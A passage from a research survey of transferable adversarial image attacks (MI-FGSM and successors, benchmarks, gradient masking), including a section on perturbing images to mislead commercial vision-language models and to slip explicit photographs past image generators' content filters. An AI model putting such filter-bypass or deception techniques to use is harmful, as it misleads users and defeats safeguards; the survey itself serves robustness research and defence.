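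Dong and colleagues also claim higher success rates in white-box attacks. Their momentum attack did succeed more often than FGSM, but its success rate was within 0.1 points of I-FGSM's on all four surrogates. Both iterative attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, as one would expect with undefended networks and a large budget, so there was almost no room for improvement. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether momentum makes a better white-box test of a model that resists attack, although later test suites did use momentum for that purpose, as part of the APGD attack.

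Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and success on the other networks rose to a peak at about μ = 1 and then fell. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM transferred less well, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. They also raised the budget from 1/255 to 40/255. Success on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, but it grew fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using momentum can reach a given success rate with a smaller change to the image.

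Even with momentum, adversarial examples eventually transfer less well as the attack takes more steps. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran both attacks on ResNet-50 for up to twenty steps and tested the resulting examples on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty, and MI-FGSM's also declined in longer runs.

### Several surrogates and the 2017 competition

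An image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. To attack K networks together, Dong and colleagues averaged their logits,

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

with weights that add up to 1, and computed the cross-entropy loss from the result. Apart from this, the attack is the same. They held out each of the four ordinary networks in turn and attacked the other three. On a held-out Inception v3, MI-FGSM with averaged logits succeeded on 87.9% of images. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses 81.9%. Logits also came first for the other three held-out networks.

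The extra surrogates contributed about as much as momentum did. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 69.8% of images with the best single surrogate, while I-FGSM, which has no momentum, fooled it on 72.1% with three surrogates.

Dong and colleagues then held out one adversarially trained network at a time and attacked the other six networks, two of them adversarially trained, in twenty steps. Against the held-out network, MI-FGSM succeeded on 37.6% and 40.3% of images for the two versions of Inception v3 and on 23.3% for Inception-ResNet v2, about twice the rates of I-FGSM. The researchers described these three networks as the most robust on ImageNet that they knew of. The 40.3% success rate means that network's robust accuracy on these images is at most 59.7% at a budget of 16/255, and the attacker did not need its gradients to show this.

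Targeted attacks were much harder. Even when each pixel could change by up to 48/255, almost a fifth of its range, MI-FGSM made a held-out Inception v3 assign the chosen wrong class to only 17.6% of images. For the adversarially trained networks, the rate was below 1%.

The attack became well known through a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers provided 5,000 images similar to those of ImageNet and set budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. Each attack produced one altered version of every image, which was then tested against all the submitted defences. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry was MI-FGSM with ten steps, μ = 1 and the averaged logits of eight networks, four of which were adversarially trained. Their targeted entry used two networks and 40 steps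 at budgets below 8/255, and five networks and 20 steps at larger ones.

The whole combination worked in the competition against defences that its designers had not seen, but this result does not separate the effect of momentum from that of the eight surrogates. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, later ran MI-FGSM with four ordinary networks as surrogates against the competition's three best defences, and it succeeded on 36.9%, 29.3% and 40.8% of images.

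### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum works because it steadies the direction of the steps, helps the attack escape poor maxima, and produces changes with a larger ℓ2 norm.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports a higher cosine similarity between successive steps for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, as evidence that momentum makes the steps steadier. This is almost bound to happen, because with μ = 1 the sum used for the tenth step includes all nine gradients used for the ninth. The measurement confirms that the method works as designed, but it doesn't explain why steadier steps should produce adversarial examples that transfer better.

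Poor maxima might explain why momentum helps attacks transfer. Networks trained for the same task learn similar but not identical class boundaries, so near an image there may be small regions that only the surrogate misclassifies. I-FGSM follows only the latest gradient and can easily end up in one of these regions, whereas accumulated gradients may carry the attack past it. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the altered image corresponding to the weights of a network in training, the surrogate to the training data and the other models to the test data. The comparison fits the finding that I-FGSM transfers less well the longer it runs. However, Dong and colleagues did not locate any such regions or show that images made with MI-FGSM avoid them. Tao, Bao and colleagues also note that nobody has proved that the heavy-ball method still avoids poor maxima when it uses only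 the sign of the accumulated gradient.

Dong and colleagues give the third explanation one sentence, but it has had the most direct test. In the worked example, both attacks keep to the ℓ∞ budget of 8, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 8 without momentum (8, 0) and 11.3 with it (8, 8). If the average gradient (0.8, 0.1) held everywhere, the loss would rise by 6.4 without momentum and by 7.2 with it. Momentum would therefore make the change 41% longer but increase the loss by only an eighth more. The same happens in real images. If the gradient of a pixel value changes sign at random, ten steps of 1.6 typically leave the value about 5 from where it started, while ten steps in one direction move it by 16.

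Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured length as the root mean square change per pixel value. At a budget of 16/255, it was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum. They then compared seven optimisation methods on four surrogates and nine targets:

- When they stopped every attack at the same surrogate loss, methods that produced longer changes mostly transferred better. Here momentum led to shorter changes than plain gradient descent, and also to worse transfer.
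- When they added a term to the loss that rewarded length, transfer improved for every method.
- When they ran each attack until the root mean square change reached 15, almost all methods transferred equally well.

The last result suggests that the update rule matters mainly because it affects the length of the change. But the result comes from an extreme setting, since a value of 15 out of a possible 16 requires nearly all pixel values to be close to their limits.

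The length of the total change can also explain the effect of the number of steps. With more steps, I-FGSM has more opportunity to undo its earlier changes, so the total change gets shorter. That would reduce transfer even without overfitting.

Still, length cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255, so its changes are longer than those of MI-FGSM, yet when transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 it succeeded on only 28.2% of images, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. The ℓ2 attacks of Dong and colleagues show the same pattern. The one-step version uses the whole ℓ2 budget at once, and the ten steps of the momentum version can at most add up to the same length, but their success rates between the same two networks were 41.0% and 67.6%. The comparison by Chen and colleagues does not contradict this, because it concerns attacks that had all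 reached a similar loss on the surrogate, which FGSM often fails to do. Most plausibly, both length and direction matter. I-FGSM finds good directions but leaves much of the budget unused, FGSM uses the budget in a poor direction, and momentum lets an attack use more of the budget in a good direction.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, propose a further explanation, based on how much the changes to different pixel values depend on each other. They measure the effect of a set of changes by the difference between the highest logit of any wrong class and the logit of the true class. If two changes each raise this difference by 1 on their own and by 3 together, their interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. (With more pixel values, the definition uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among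 its contributors.) Strong interactions suggest that the changes are tuned to one particular network and that removing a few would make the rest ineffective.

In experiments with ResNet and DenseNet networks, changes with larger interactions transferred less well. All attacks were stopped at the same ℓ2 norm, so the size of the changes cannot explain this correlation. The same study also proves that momentum reduces interactions in most cases, but for a different update rule from MI-FGSM's. That rule uses the plain average of all gradients so far instead of the sum and does not take the sign, because otherwise the changes would differ in size and the comparison would be unfair. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to twelve attacks and likewise ignores the sign and clipping operations. In MI-FGSM, taking the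 sign turns steady gradients into large changes, so these proofs omit a step that probably contributes much of the method's effect.

### Looking ahead and averaging over neighbours

Most later rules change the point at which the attack computes the gradient. Lin and colleagues adapted a method by Yurii Nesterov, which first makes the jump that the accumulated gradients suggest and computes the new gradient there:

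x′ₜ = xₜ + αμgₜ

NI-FGSM is otherwise the same as MI-FGSM, but it uses the gradient at x′ₜ instead of at xₜ. The aim is to correct course before overshooting rather than after. In the paper's tests with 4 to 16 steps, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at every number of steps.

An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. If each gradient is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, the jump changes a typical pixel value by less than 0.0001 out of 255, which can hardly matter. The reported gains presumably come from code that scales the gradient differently, for example by dividing it by its mean absolute value. The choice of scaling makes no difference in MI-FGSM, because taking the sign removes the scale.

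Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, use the gradients at random points near the current image. They define

V(x) = (average gradient at N random neighbours of x) − (gradient at x)

and add the V of the previous step to the current gradient before normalising it. If the image had not moved between the two steps, the result would be exactly the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Peculiarities of the surrogate at a single point therefore have less influence. With N = 20 neighbours, each step takes 21 gradient computations instead of one.

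Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, found that looking ahead along the previous step's gradient alone (PI-FGSM) worked better than looking ahead along the accumulated sum. Their main method, EMI-FGSM, takes eleven points on a line through the current image in the direction of the previous average gradient, and adds the mean of the gradients at those points to the sum.

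Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, changed the step instead. They use Adam, a common method for training neural networks, which divides each value's accumulated gradient by the square root of its accumulated squared gradient. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so taking the sign afterwards would reduce the attack to MI-FGSM. Their attack therefore takes steps of a preset ℓ2 length, which shrinks over time, and clips the result to the ℓ∞ budget.

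All of these researchers used Inception v3 as a surrogate for Inception v4, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps:

| Rule | Gradients per step | MI-FGSM in the same test | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov (NI-FGSM) | 1 | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| Adam (AI-FGM) | 1 | 54.3% | 60.7% |
| Previous gradient (PI-FGSM) | 1 | 44.5% | 60.2% |
| Enhanced momentum (EMI-FGSM) | 11 | 44.5% | 72.7% |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 21 | 43.6% | 71.7% |
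| Variance tuning with Nesterov (VNI-FGSM) | 21 | 43.6% | 76.5% |

The success rates for MI-FGSM itself range from 43.6% to 54.3%, and Dong and colleagues had reported 48.8%, all with the same nominal settings. The studies used different samples of images, and their code may also have differed. An attack's gain over MI-FGSM is therefore meaningful only when both were tested in the same study. Adam and PI-FGSM have similar success rates, 60.7% and 60.2%, but Adam improved on the MI-FGSM result in its study by 6 points and PI-FGSM by 16.

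The largest gains also take the most computation. A ten-step attack with variance tuning needs 210 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The difference matters little to a tester with 1,000 images, but it means the attacks are not compared at equal computation. In Wang and He's tests, looking ahead with the accumulated sum hardly helped against adversarially trained networks. On one adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rate was 13.1% for MI-FGSM and 13.5% for NI-FGSM. Variance tuning raised it to 32.8%.

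### Convergence

Momentum can make the search worse. In the earlier example, where the loss changes by 6k − k², I-FGSM with steps of size 2 alternates between k = 2 and k = 4, where the gain is 8. With the same steps and μ = 1, MI-FGSM moves to 2 and 4, then to 6, because the gradient sum is still positive although the slope has turned negative. In the fourth step the sum is exactly zero, so a four-step attack ends at k = 6, where the gain is 0. A longer attack would keep swinging between 0 and 6. A different group of changes addresses the size of the steps.

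Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, trace this failure to converge to the sign function. Their attack, AdaMI, divides the sum for each pixel value by the root of a running average of its past squares:

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ + (1 − β)gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (α/√t) · gₜ₊₁/√vₜ₊₁

followed by projection onto the allowed set. When the sum for a pixel value is small compared with its recent past, as it is when the value has just passed a peak, the step is small too. If β = 0, the fraction is simply the sign of the sum, as in MI-FGSM.

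The convergence proof for AdaMI assumes that the loss is concave on the allowed set, which means that it has no separate peaks and no dips. The stated justification is that the allowed set is small, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in such sets. The proof also applies to the average of the images from all iterations, while the attack returns the last one.

The gains are modest. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, success rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception v3 and from 47.2% to 51.5% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. When Tao, Long and colleagues added the same scaling to variance tuning and enhanced momentum, success on Inception v3 rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points, or five or six images in a thousand. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how much the altered images as a group differ statistically from the originals, with a higher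 score meaning more visible changes. I-FGSM scored 11.7, MI-FGSM 30.3 and AdaMI 34.6. Some of AdaMI's gain may therefore come from making larger changes to the images, and the same may be true of momentum.

Tao, Dai and colleagues identify a similar problem in *The Power of Decaying Steps*. The sign of a gradient g is g/|g|, so a step of size α along the sign is a gradient step with a multiplier of α/|g|. Near a peak the gradient shrinks and the multiplier grows, just when the steps should get smaller. They therefore never let the multiplier for any pixel value increase. For a concave loss, they prove that the gap to the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

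This account of why long attacks transfer badly conflicts with that of Dong and colleagues. If I-FGSM overfits the surrogate by maximising its loss too well, a better optimiser should make transfer worse, but if I-FGSM fails to converge, a better optimiser should improve transfer. AdaMI increased the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM and also transferred slightly better. This favours the convergence explanation, but the evidence is weak because of the larger changes.

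In the most recent proposal, *AggMo-Enhanced Momentum Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single decay factor cannot capture both short-term and long-term patterns in the gradients. They keep several sums with different decay factors and step along a weighted combination of them. This step can replace the momentum step in MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM or VMI-FGSM, and they report significantly better transfer. The difference between short-term and long-term patterns is limited in a ten-step attack, so the method may help more in longer attacks.

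## Testing a model with attacks made on another

A transfer test attacks a target model with images altered to fool another model, called the surrogate. If such an image also fools the target, an attacker can exploit the weakness without seeing the target's weights. If it doesn't, the target may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or the surrogate may have different weaknesses.

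Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, report a case in which the result depended mostly on the surrogate. They attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier at 16/255 with two dozen attacks based on ResNet-50. The classifier got 22.2% of the unaltered images wrong, and under all but one of the attacks its error rate stayed between 21.7% and 26.0%. The remaining attack, which used an adversarially trained surrogate, raised the error rate to 62.0%. Without that attack, the lowest accuracy measured would have been 74% instead of 38%.

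Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, have a name for this kind of gap:

obscurity = (average loss under the worst allowed changes) − (average loss under the attack used)

A model with high obscurity to an attack has many adversarial examples that the attack misses. Nobody can compute a large network's true vulnerability exactly, but a tester can still ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if there were any. A white-box attack can get closer to the target's highest loss with more steps and restarts. A transfer attack with unlimited computation would find the worst image for the surrogate, which the target might still classify correctly.

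### A defence that passed only the transfer test

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, placed a denoising network (HGD) in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained HGD on attacked images so that the classifier's outputs for the denoised image would match its outputs for the clean one. They reported that HGD made the classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. HGD won the defence track of the NIPS competition in which MI-FGSM won both attack tracks. Dong and Liao co-wrote the papers on both methods.

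However, Uesato and colleagues point out that the "white-box" test was a transfer test. The defended model computes m(t(x)), where t is the denoiser and m is the classifier, but the attack followed the gradient of m alone. It found changes that made m misclassify an image, but t had learned to undo such changes before the image reached m. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet at 2/255, the defended model kept 75% accuracy.

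The denoiser is itself a neural network, so m(t(x)) is differentiable and the chain rule gives its gradient. Uesato and colleagues used this gradient to run PGD on the whole function at the same budget, and accuracy fell to 0%. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) also reports 0% accuracy with unmodified PGD. The same attack could make the model assign any chosen wrong class to every image.

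Some defenders limit their claim to transfer attacks from the start. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, call the white-box attacker unrealistic and defend only against attackers who use publicly available models as surrogates. They tested their defence with 24 such models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. A transfer test at the stated budget is the appropriate test for such a claim. (The strongest attack that Zhao and colleagues tried fooled PubDef on 99.3% of images, but at 16/255, four times the original budget.)

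### What other methods change in the gradient

At each step, MI-FGSM adds the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image, ∇L(xₜ), to a running total. Most other transfer methods replace this gradient but keep the momentum step, so an attacker can combine them with MI-FGSM and with each other.

**Resizing and padding (DI).** At each step the attacker resizes the image at random, pads it to a fixed size and computes the gradient through this transformation T:

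g = ∇ₓ L(T(xₜ))

The attack uses the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to the original pixel values. Because the transformation T is different at every step, the momentum sum combines gradients from versions of the image with different sizes and positions. Pixel changes that work only for one particular alignment with the surrogate's filters tend to cancel out.

**Translation smoothing (TI).** This method aims at changes that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Instead of computing a gradient for every shifted copy, the attacker blurs a single gradient with a Gaussian kernel W:

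g = W ∗ ∇L(xₜ)

Suppose three neighbouring pixel values have gradients 1, −0.4 and 1, and the kernel has weights ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle gradient becomes 0.25 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.3, so its sign changes and the attack moves all three pixel values in the same direction. The shortcut assumes that shifting the image shifts the gradient by the same amount, which is only roughly true.

**Scaled copies (SI).** Here the attacker multiplies all pixel values by several factors s₁, …, s_m and averages the gradients:

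g = (1/m) · (sum of ∇ₓ L(sᵢxₜ) over all i)

Each step therefore takes m gradient computations. A related attack, Admix, first mixes in a small portion of an image from another class.

**Feature-level losses.** Cross-entropy depends on the surrogate's last layer, which is often specific to that network. Feature attacks use the output f_l of an intermediate layer instead and push it away from its value for the original image:

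g = ∇ₓ d(f_l(xₜ), f_l(x))

where d is a measure of distance. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives more weight to features that matter for the true class, which it identifies by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image. On a DenseNet-121 target, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 97.5% for FIA and 61.8% for a plain feature distance, which was worse than the 79.6% of ordinary PGD. A middle layer worked best for all the single-layer attacks they compared.

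**Surrogate ensembles.** If an attacker averages the logits of K networks with weights w₁, …, w_K, the gradient is

g = sum over k of w_k · [ −(1 − p(y)) ∇z_k(y) + (sum of p(j) ∇z_k(j) over the wrong classes j) ]

where z_k are the logits of network k and the probabilities p come from the averaged logits. A pixel change that affects only one network counts only with that network's weight.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran these methods on top of MI-FGSM at 16/255 with ten steps. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate in every row except the last, where they used four convolutional networks, including Inception v3. DiffPure is a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

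| Attack | Inception v3 | Vision transformer (ViT) | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 37.4% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| With resizing and padding | 57.1% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% |
| With translation smoothing | 38.9% | 15.3% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| With scaled copies | 52.1% | 24.5% | 35.6% | 17.7% |
| With four surrogates | (surrogate) | 32.2% | 63.0% | 20.6% |

Smoothing the gradients barely helps against the undefended networks but more than doubles the attack's success rate against DiffPure. This is probably because blurred gradients produce smoother changes to the image, which a defence built around random pixel noise removes less well.

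Momentum helps attacks transfer partly by making the total change to the image larger, but resizing works differently. Zhao and colleagues measured how visible each attack's changes were at a limit of 16/255. Their signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a root mean square change per pixel value of about 10.0 (out of 255) for PGD, 10.2 for DI, which uses resizing, and 14.6 for MI-FGSM, which uses momentum. Yet on DenseNet-121, DI succeeded on 99.0% of images and MI-FGSM on 85.7%. DI used more computation, with 50 steps and five copies of the image per step, compared with ten steps and one copy for MI-FGSM. But DI must have found a better direction, since its changes were hardly larger than PGD's.

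### Rerunning the attacks under common conditions

Most of these methods first appeared in papers that reported better transfer than earlier attacks, but the papers often used different images, networks and amounts of computation. Four groups have since rerun many of the methods under shared settings.

Wang, Ge and colleagues built TransferAttack, a benchmark that covers more than a hundred attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images to test each untargeted attack on eight undefended networks and five defences. Among 27 attacks that differ mainly in how they compute or accumulate gradients, MI-FGSM ranks joint 21st, with an average success rate of 38.3%. This average includes the surrogate, on which almost every attack succeeds. On the other twelve models, MI-FGSM averages 33.1%, compared with 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM. The best attack in the group, MEF, searches for images whose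 whole neighbourhood has a high loss, and it averages 75.7% on the same twelve models.

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks on 5,000 images and gave similar attacks the same number of input copies. Their ranking had 25 entries because it also included PGD and a second version of one attack. MI-FGSM came 19th on DenseNet-121 and 18th on a vision transformer. MI-FGSM and its two look-ahead variants, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, transferred best within the first ten steps and could get worse after that. Most other iterative attacks needed about 50 steps, so comparing every attack after ten steps favours momentum.

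*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark containing over 30 methods. Its main tests used ten surrogates, 5,000 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The score is the target model's accuracy under attack, so lower scores mean stronger attacks. Average accuracy was 91.58% under plain I-FGSM. The best combination added random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used one of three momentum rules. Average accuracy was then 42.46% with MI-FGSM, 42.45% with NI-FGSM and 42.42% with PI-FGSM, a difference of about two images in 5,000 between the highest and lowest.

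The paper that introduced PI-FGSM reported a lead of almost 16 points over MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues also found PI-FGSM ahead when each attack ran on its own, with 92.1% against 85.7% on DenseNet-121. But looking ahead apparently adds little once an attack collects gradients from many altered versions of the image.

The fourth benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), tested 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target, in 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one separately. In TransferAttack, however, SIA ranks sixth among 19 input-transformation attacks, with an average of 71.1%, compared with 91.2% for the leader, OPS.

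These comparisons overturn several claims of progress. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the target and 20 copies for each method, Zhao and colleagues found that DI succeeded on 76.46% of images and variance tuning, which averages gradients at random neighbours of the image, on 68.62%. Variance tuning had seemed to improve on DI, which succeeded on 65.38% with one copy. DI also beat the later methods SI and Admix when each had the same number of copies.

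Li, Guo and colleagues found that variance tuning was weaker than a simpler attack that adds random noise to the image and averages the same number of gradients. Similar baselines also beat two other attacks, including one that penalises interactions between pixel changes, as the theory of Wang, Ren and colleagues recommends. So the averaging may account for most of these attacks' success. This makes the success of the interaction penalty weaker evidence for the theory than it first seemed, though it doesn't disprove the theory.

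Other gains disappear when the baseline is stronger. When Li, Guo and colleagues added a feature attack called NAA to I-FGSM, the average accuracy in TA-Bench fell from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they added it to their best combination, accuracy was 42.60%, slightly higher than without NAA. In TransferAttack, AI-FGTM, which uses the Adam optimiser, has an average success rate of 36.3%, two percentage points lower than the older MI-FGSM.

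The benchmarks do not always agree. Admix averages 56.6% and DI 49.6% in TransferAttack, but Zhao and colleagues found the reverse order. TransferAttack does not equalise the number of gradients, which probably explains much of the difference. The results for HGD are harder to explain. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255 in both benchmarks, I-FGSM fooled HGD on 5.9% of images in TransferAttack, while PGD fooled it on 84.5% in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The surrogate's weights may have differed, since Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend a newer and more robust set for ResNets. A transfer attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact models used.

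### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Adversarial examples transfer less well between convolutional networks and vision transformers than from one convolutional network to another. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, while vision transformers divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another through a mechanism called attention. When Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 37% to 58% of images against three other convolutional networks and on 15% to 28% against four transformers.

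The gap depends on the direction. Li, Guo and colleagues ran the same attack at 8/255 from ResNet-50 and from the transformer ViT-B, and measured how much accuracy the targets kept:

| Surrogate | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers | All nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.7% to 29.4% | 36.8% to 48.3% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B | 28.3% to 37.2% | 15.6% to 28.8% | 28.8% |

ViT-B is the better surrogate on average and has a better worst result than ResNet-50, so Li, Guo and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates. But ResNet-50 is far better for a target like VGG-19, whose accuracy falls to 2.7% under attacks made on ResNet-50 and to 28.3% under attacks made on ViT-B. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would do well to use both surrogates.

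How a surrogate was trained also affects how well attacks transfer. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but one attack designed for transformers reduced the targets' accuracy to 35.9% when it used ViT-B as the surrogate, 24.7% with BEiT-B and 18.6% with DeiT-B. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy.

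A transformer can therefore look robust simply because the tester made the attacks on convolutional networks. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the target model with a transformer gave better protection than several purpose-built defences. But this protection depends on the attack. In TransferAttack, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

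### Commercial systems

Image perturbations also transfer to systems whose architecture and training data are secret. Zhao and colleagues sent 100 images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, and counted an attack as successful if the top label changed. At 16/255, PGD changed it on 55% of images, MI-FGSM on 61% and the strongest attack on 94%. This measure is lenient because a change from one suitable label to another also counts.

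*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) tested commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacks used PGD on public CLIP models as surrogates. CLIP models represent images and text in a common space, so an attacker can bring an image's representation closer to that of another image or a phrase. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in most tests.

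In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". They asked each system five times per photograph whether the event was real, and counted an attack as successful if the system called the event fake. In another test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble one another, which gave 90 images. They recorded how often a system named the person the image was altered to resemble, and how often it failed to name the person actually shown.

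| System | Calls a real event fake | Names the intended person | Fails to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | (declines) | (declines) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | (declines) | (declines) |

The Gemini figures are for 3 Pro Image Preview on the events and 3.1 Pro on the people. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people in photographs. Zhang and colleagues write that every system except Claude was fooled in most cases in the first test, though Qwen's rate, 19 of 40 answers, is just under half. The last column overstates the attacker's control, because an answer that names nobody also counts as a success. The criterion in the middle column is stricter, and its rates of 22% to 54% are high for targeted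 transfer. Dong and colleagues had produced the chosen wrong class on a held-out ImageNet network for only 17.6% of images, with a budget six times as large.

A third test concerned content filters. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. Zhang and colleagues then altered the photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears, producing 100 images. The generators accepted 70% to 100% of these, depending on the generator and the type of toy. This is the clearest of the three results because the same generators had refused every unaltered photograph.

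Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, since a real attacker could try several versions of an image and keep the best. For the same reason, the rates do not reliably show which system is most robust. All the images were made using CLIP surrogates, which may resemble one company's image encoder more than another's. Another attack, with a budget of 32/255, altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement to the surrogates. Claude Opus 4.6, the system least often fooled about historical events, called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five trials, as did four of the other systems. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

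## How a defence can survive an attack without being robust

A white-box attacker has the gradient of the model under test, so a failed attack cannot be due to a poor surrogate model. The attack can still fail if the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even when the model has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model's accuracy under such an attack is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but it can be far above the true value.

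A network can learn to mask its gradients, as the networks trained against single-step attacks did. The design of a defence can also mask them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this "obfuscated gradients" and trace it to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

### Vanishing gradients

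Large logits alone can make the gradient vanish. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that the logit of the true class is higher than the other by a margin m. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇loss = p(wrong) · (∇z(wrong) − ∇z(true)), where p(wrong) = e^−m / (1 + e^−m)

The bracket gives the direction of the gradient. The factor p(wrong) affects only the gradient's length, which FGSM and PGD discard when they take the sign. So in exact arithmetic, a very confident model is no harder to attack than an unsure one.

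Computers, however, usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and the smallest positive number in that format is about 1.4 × 10^−45. With a margin of 110, p(wrong) is about e^−110, or 1.7 × 10^−48, which the computer stores as zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so the attack does not change the image. If the attacker divides all logits by 10, the margin becomes 11, p(wrong) is about 0.000017, and the gradient is no longer zero. The division does not change which logit is highest, so both versions of the model make the same decisions and have exactly the same adversarial examples.

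Rounding distorts the gradient at much smaller margins. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. At a margin of 20, the computer rounds p(true) to exactly 1, so the factor 1 − p(true) that multiplies the true logit's gradient becomes zero, while p(wrong), about 2 × 10^−9, stays nonzero. The attack's gradient then keeps the term for raising the wrong logit but loses the term for lowering the true one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as key reasons why attacks using cross-entropy loss overestimate robustness.

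Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD barely reduced its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant was alone enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. In their main comparison, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under an attack on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on cross-entropy alone.

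The most extreme case in the same study is a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. At 8/255 it kept 89.48% accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy and 0.00% under the same kind of attack on another loss. That loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

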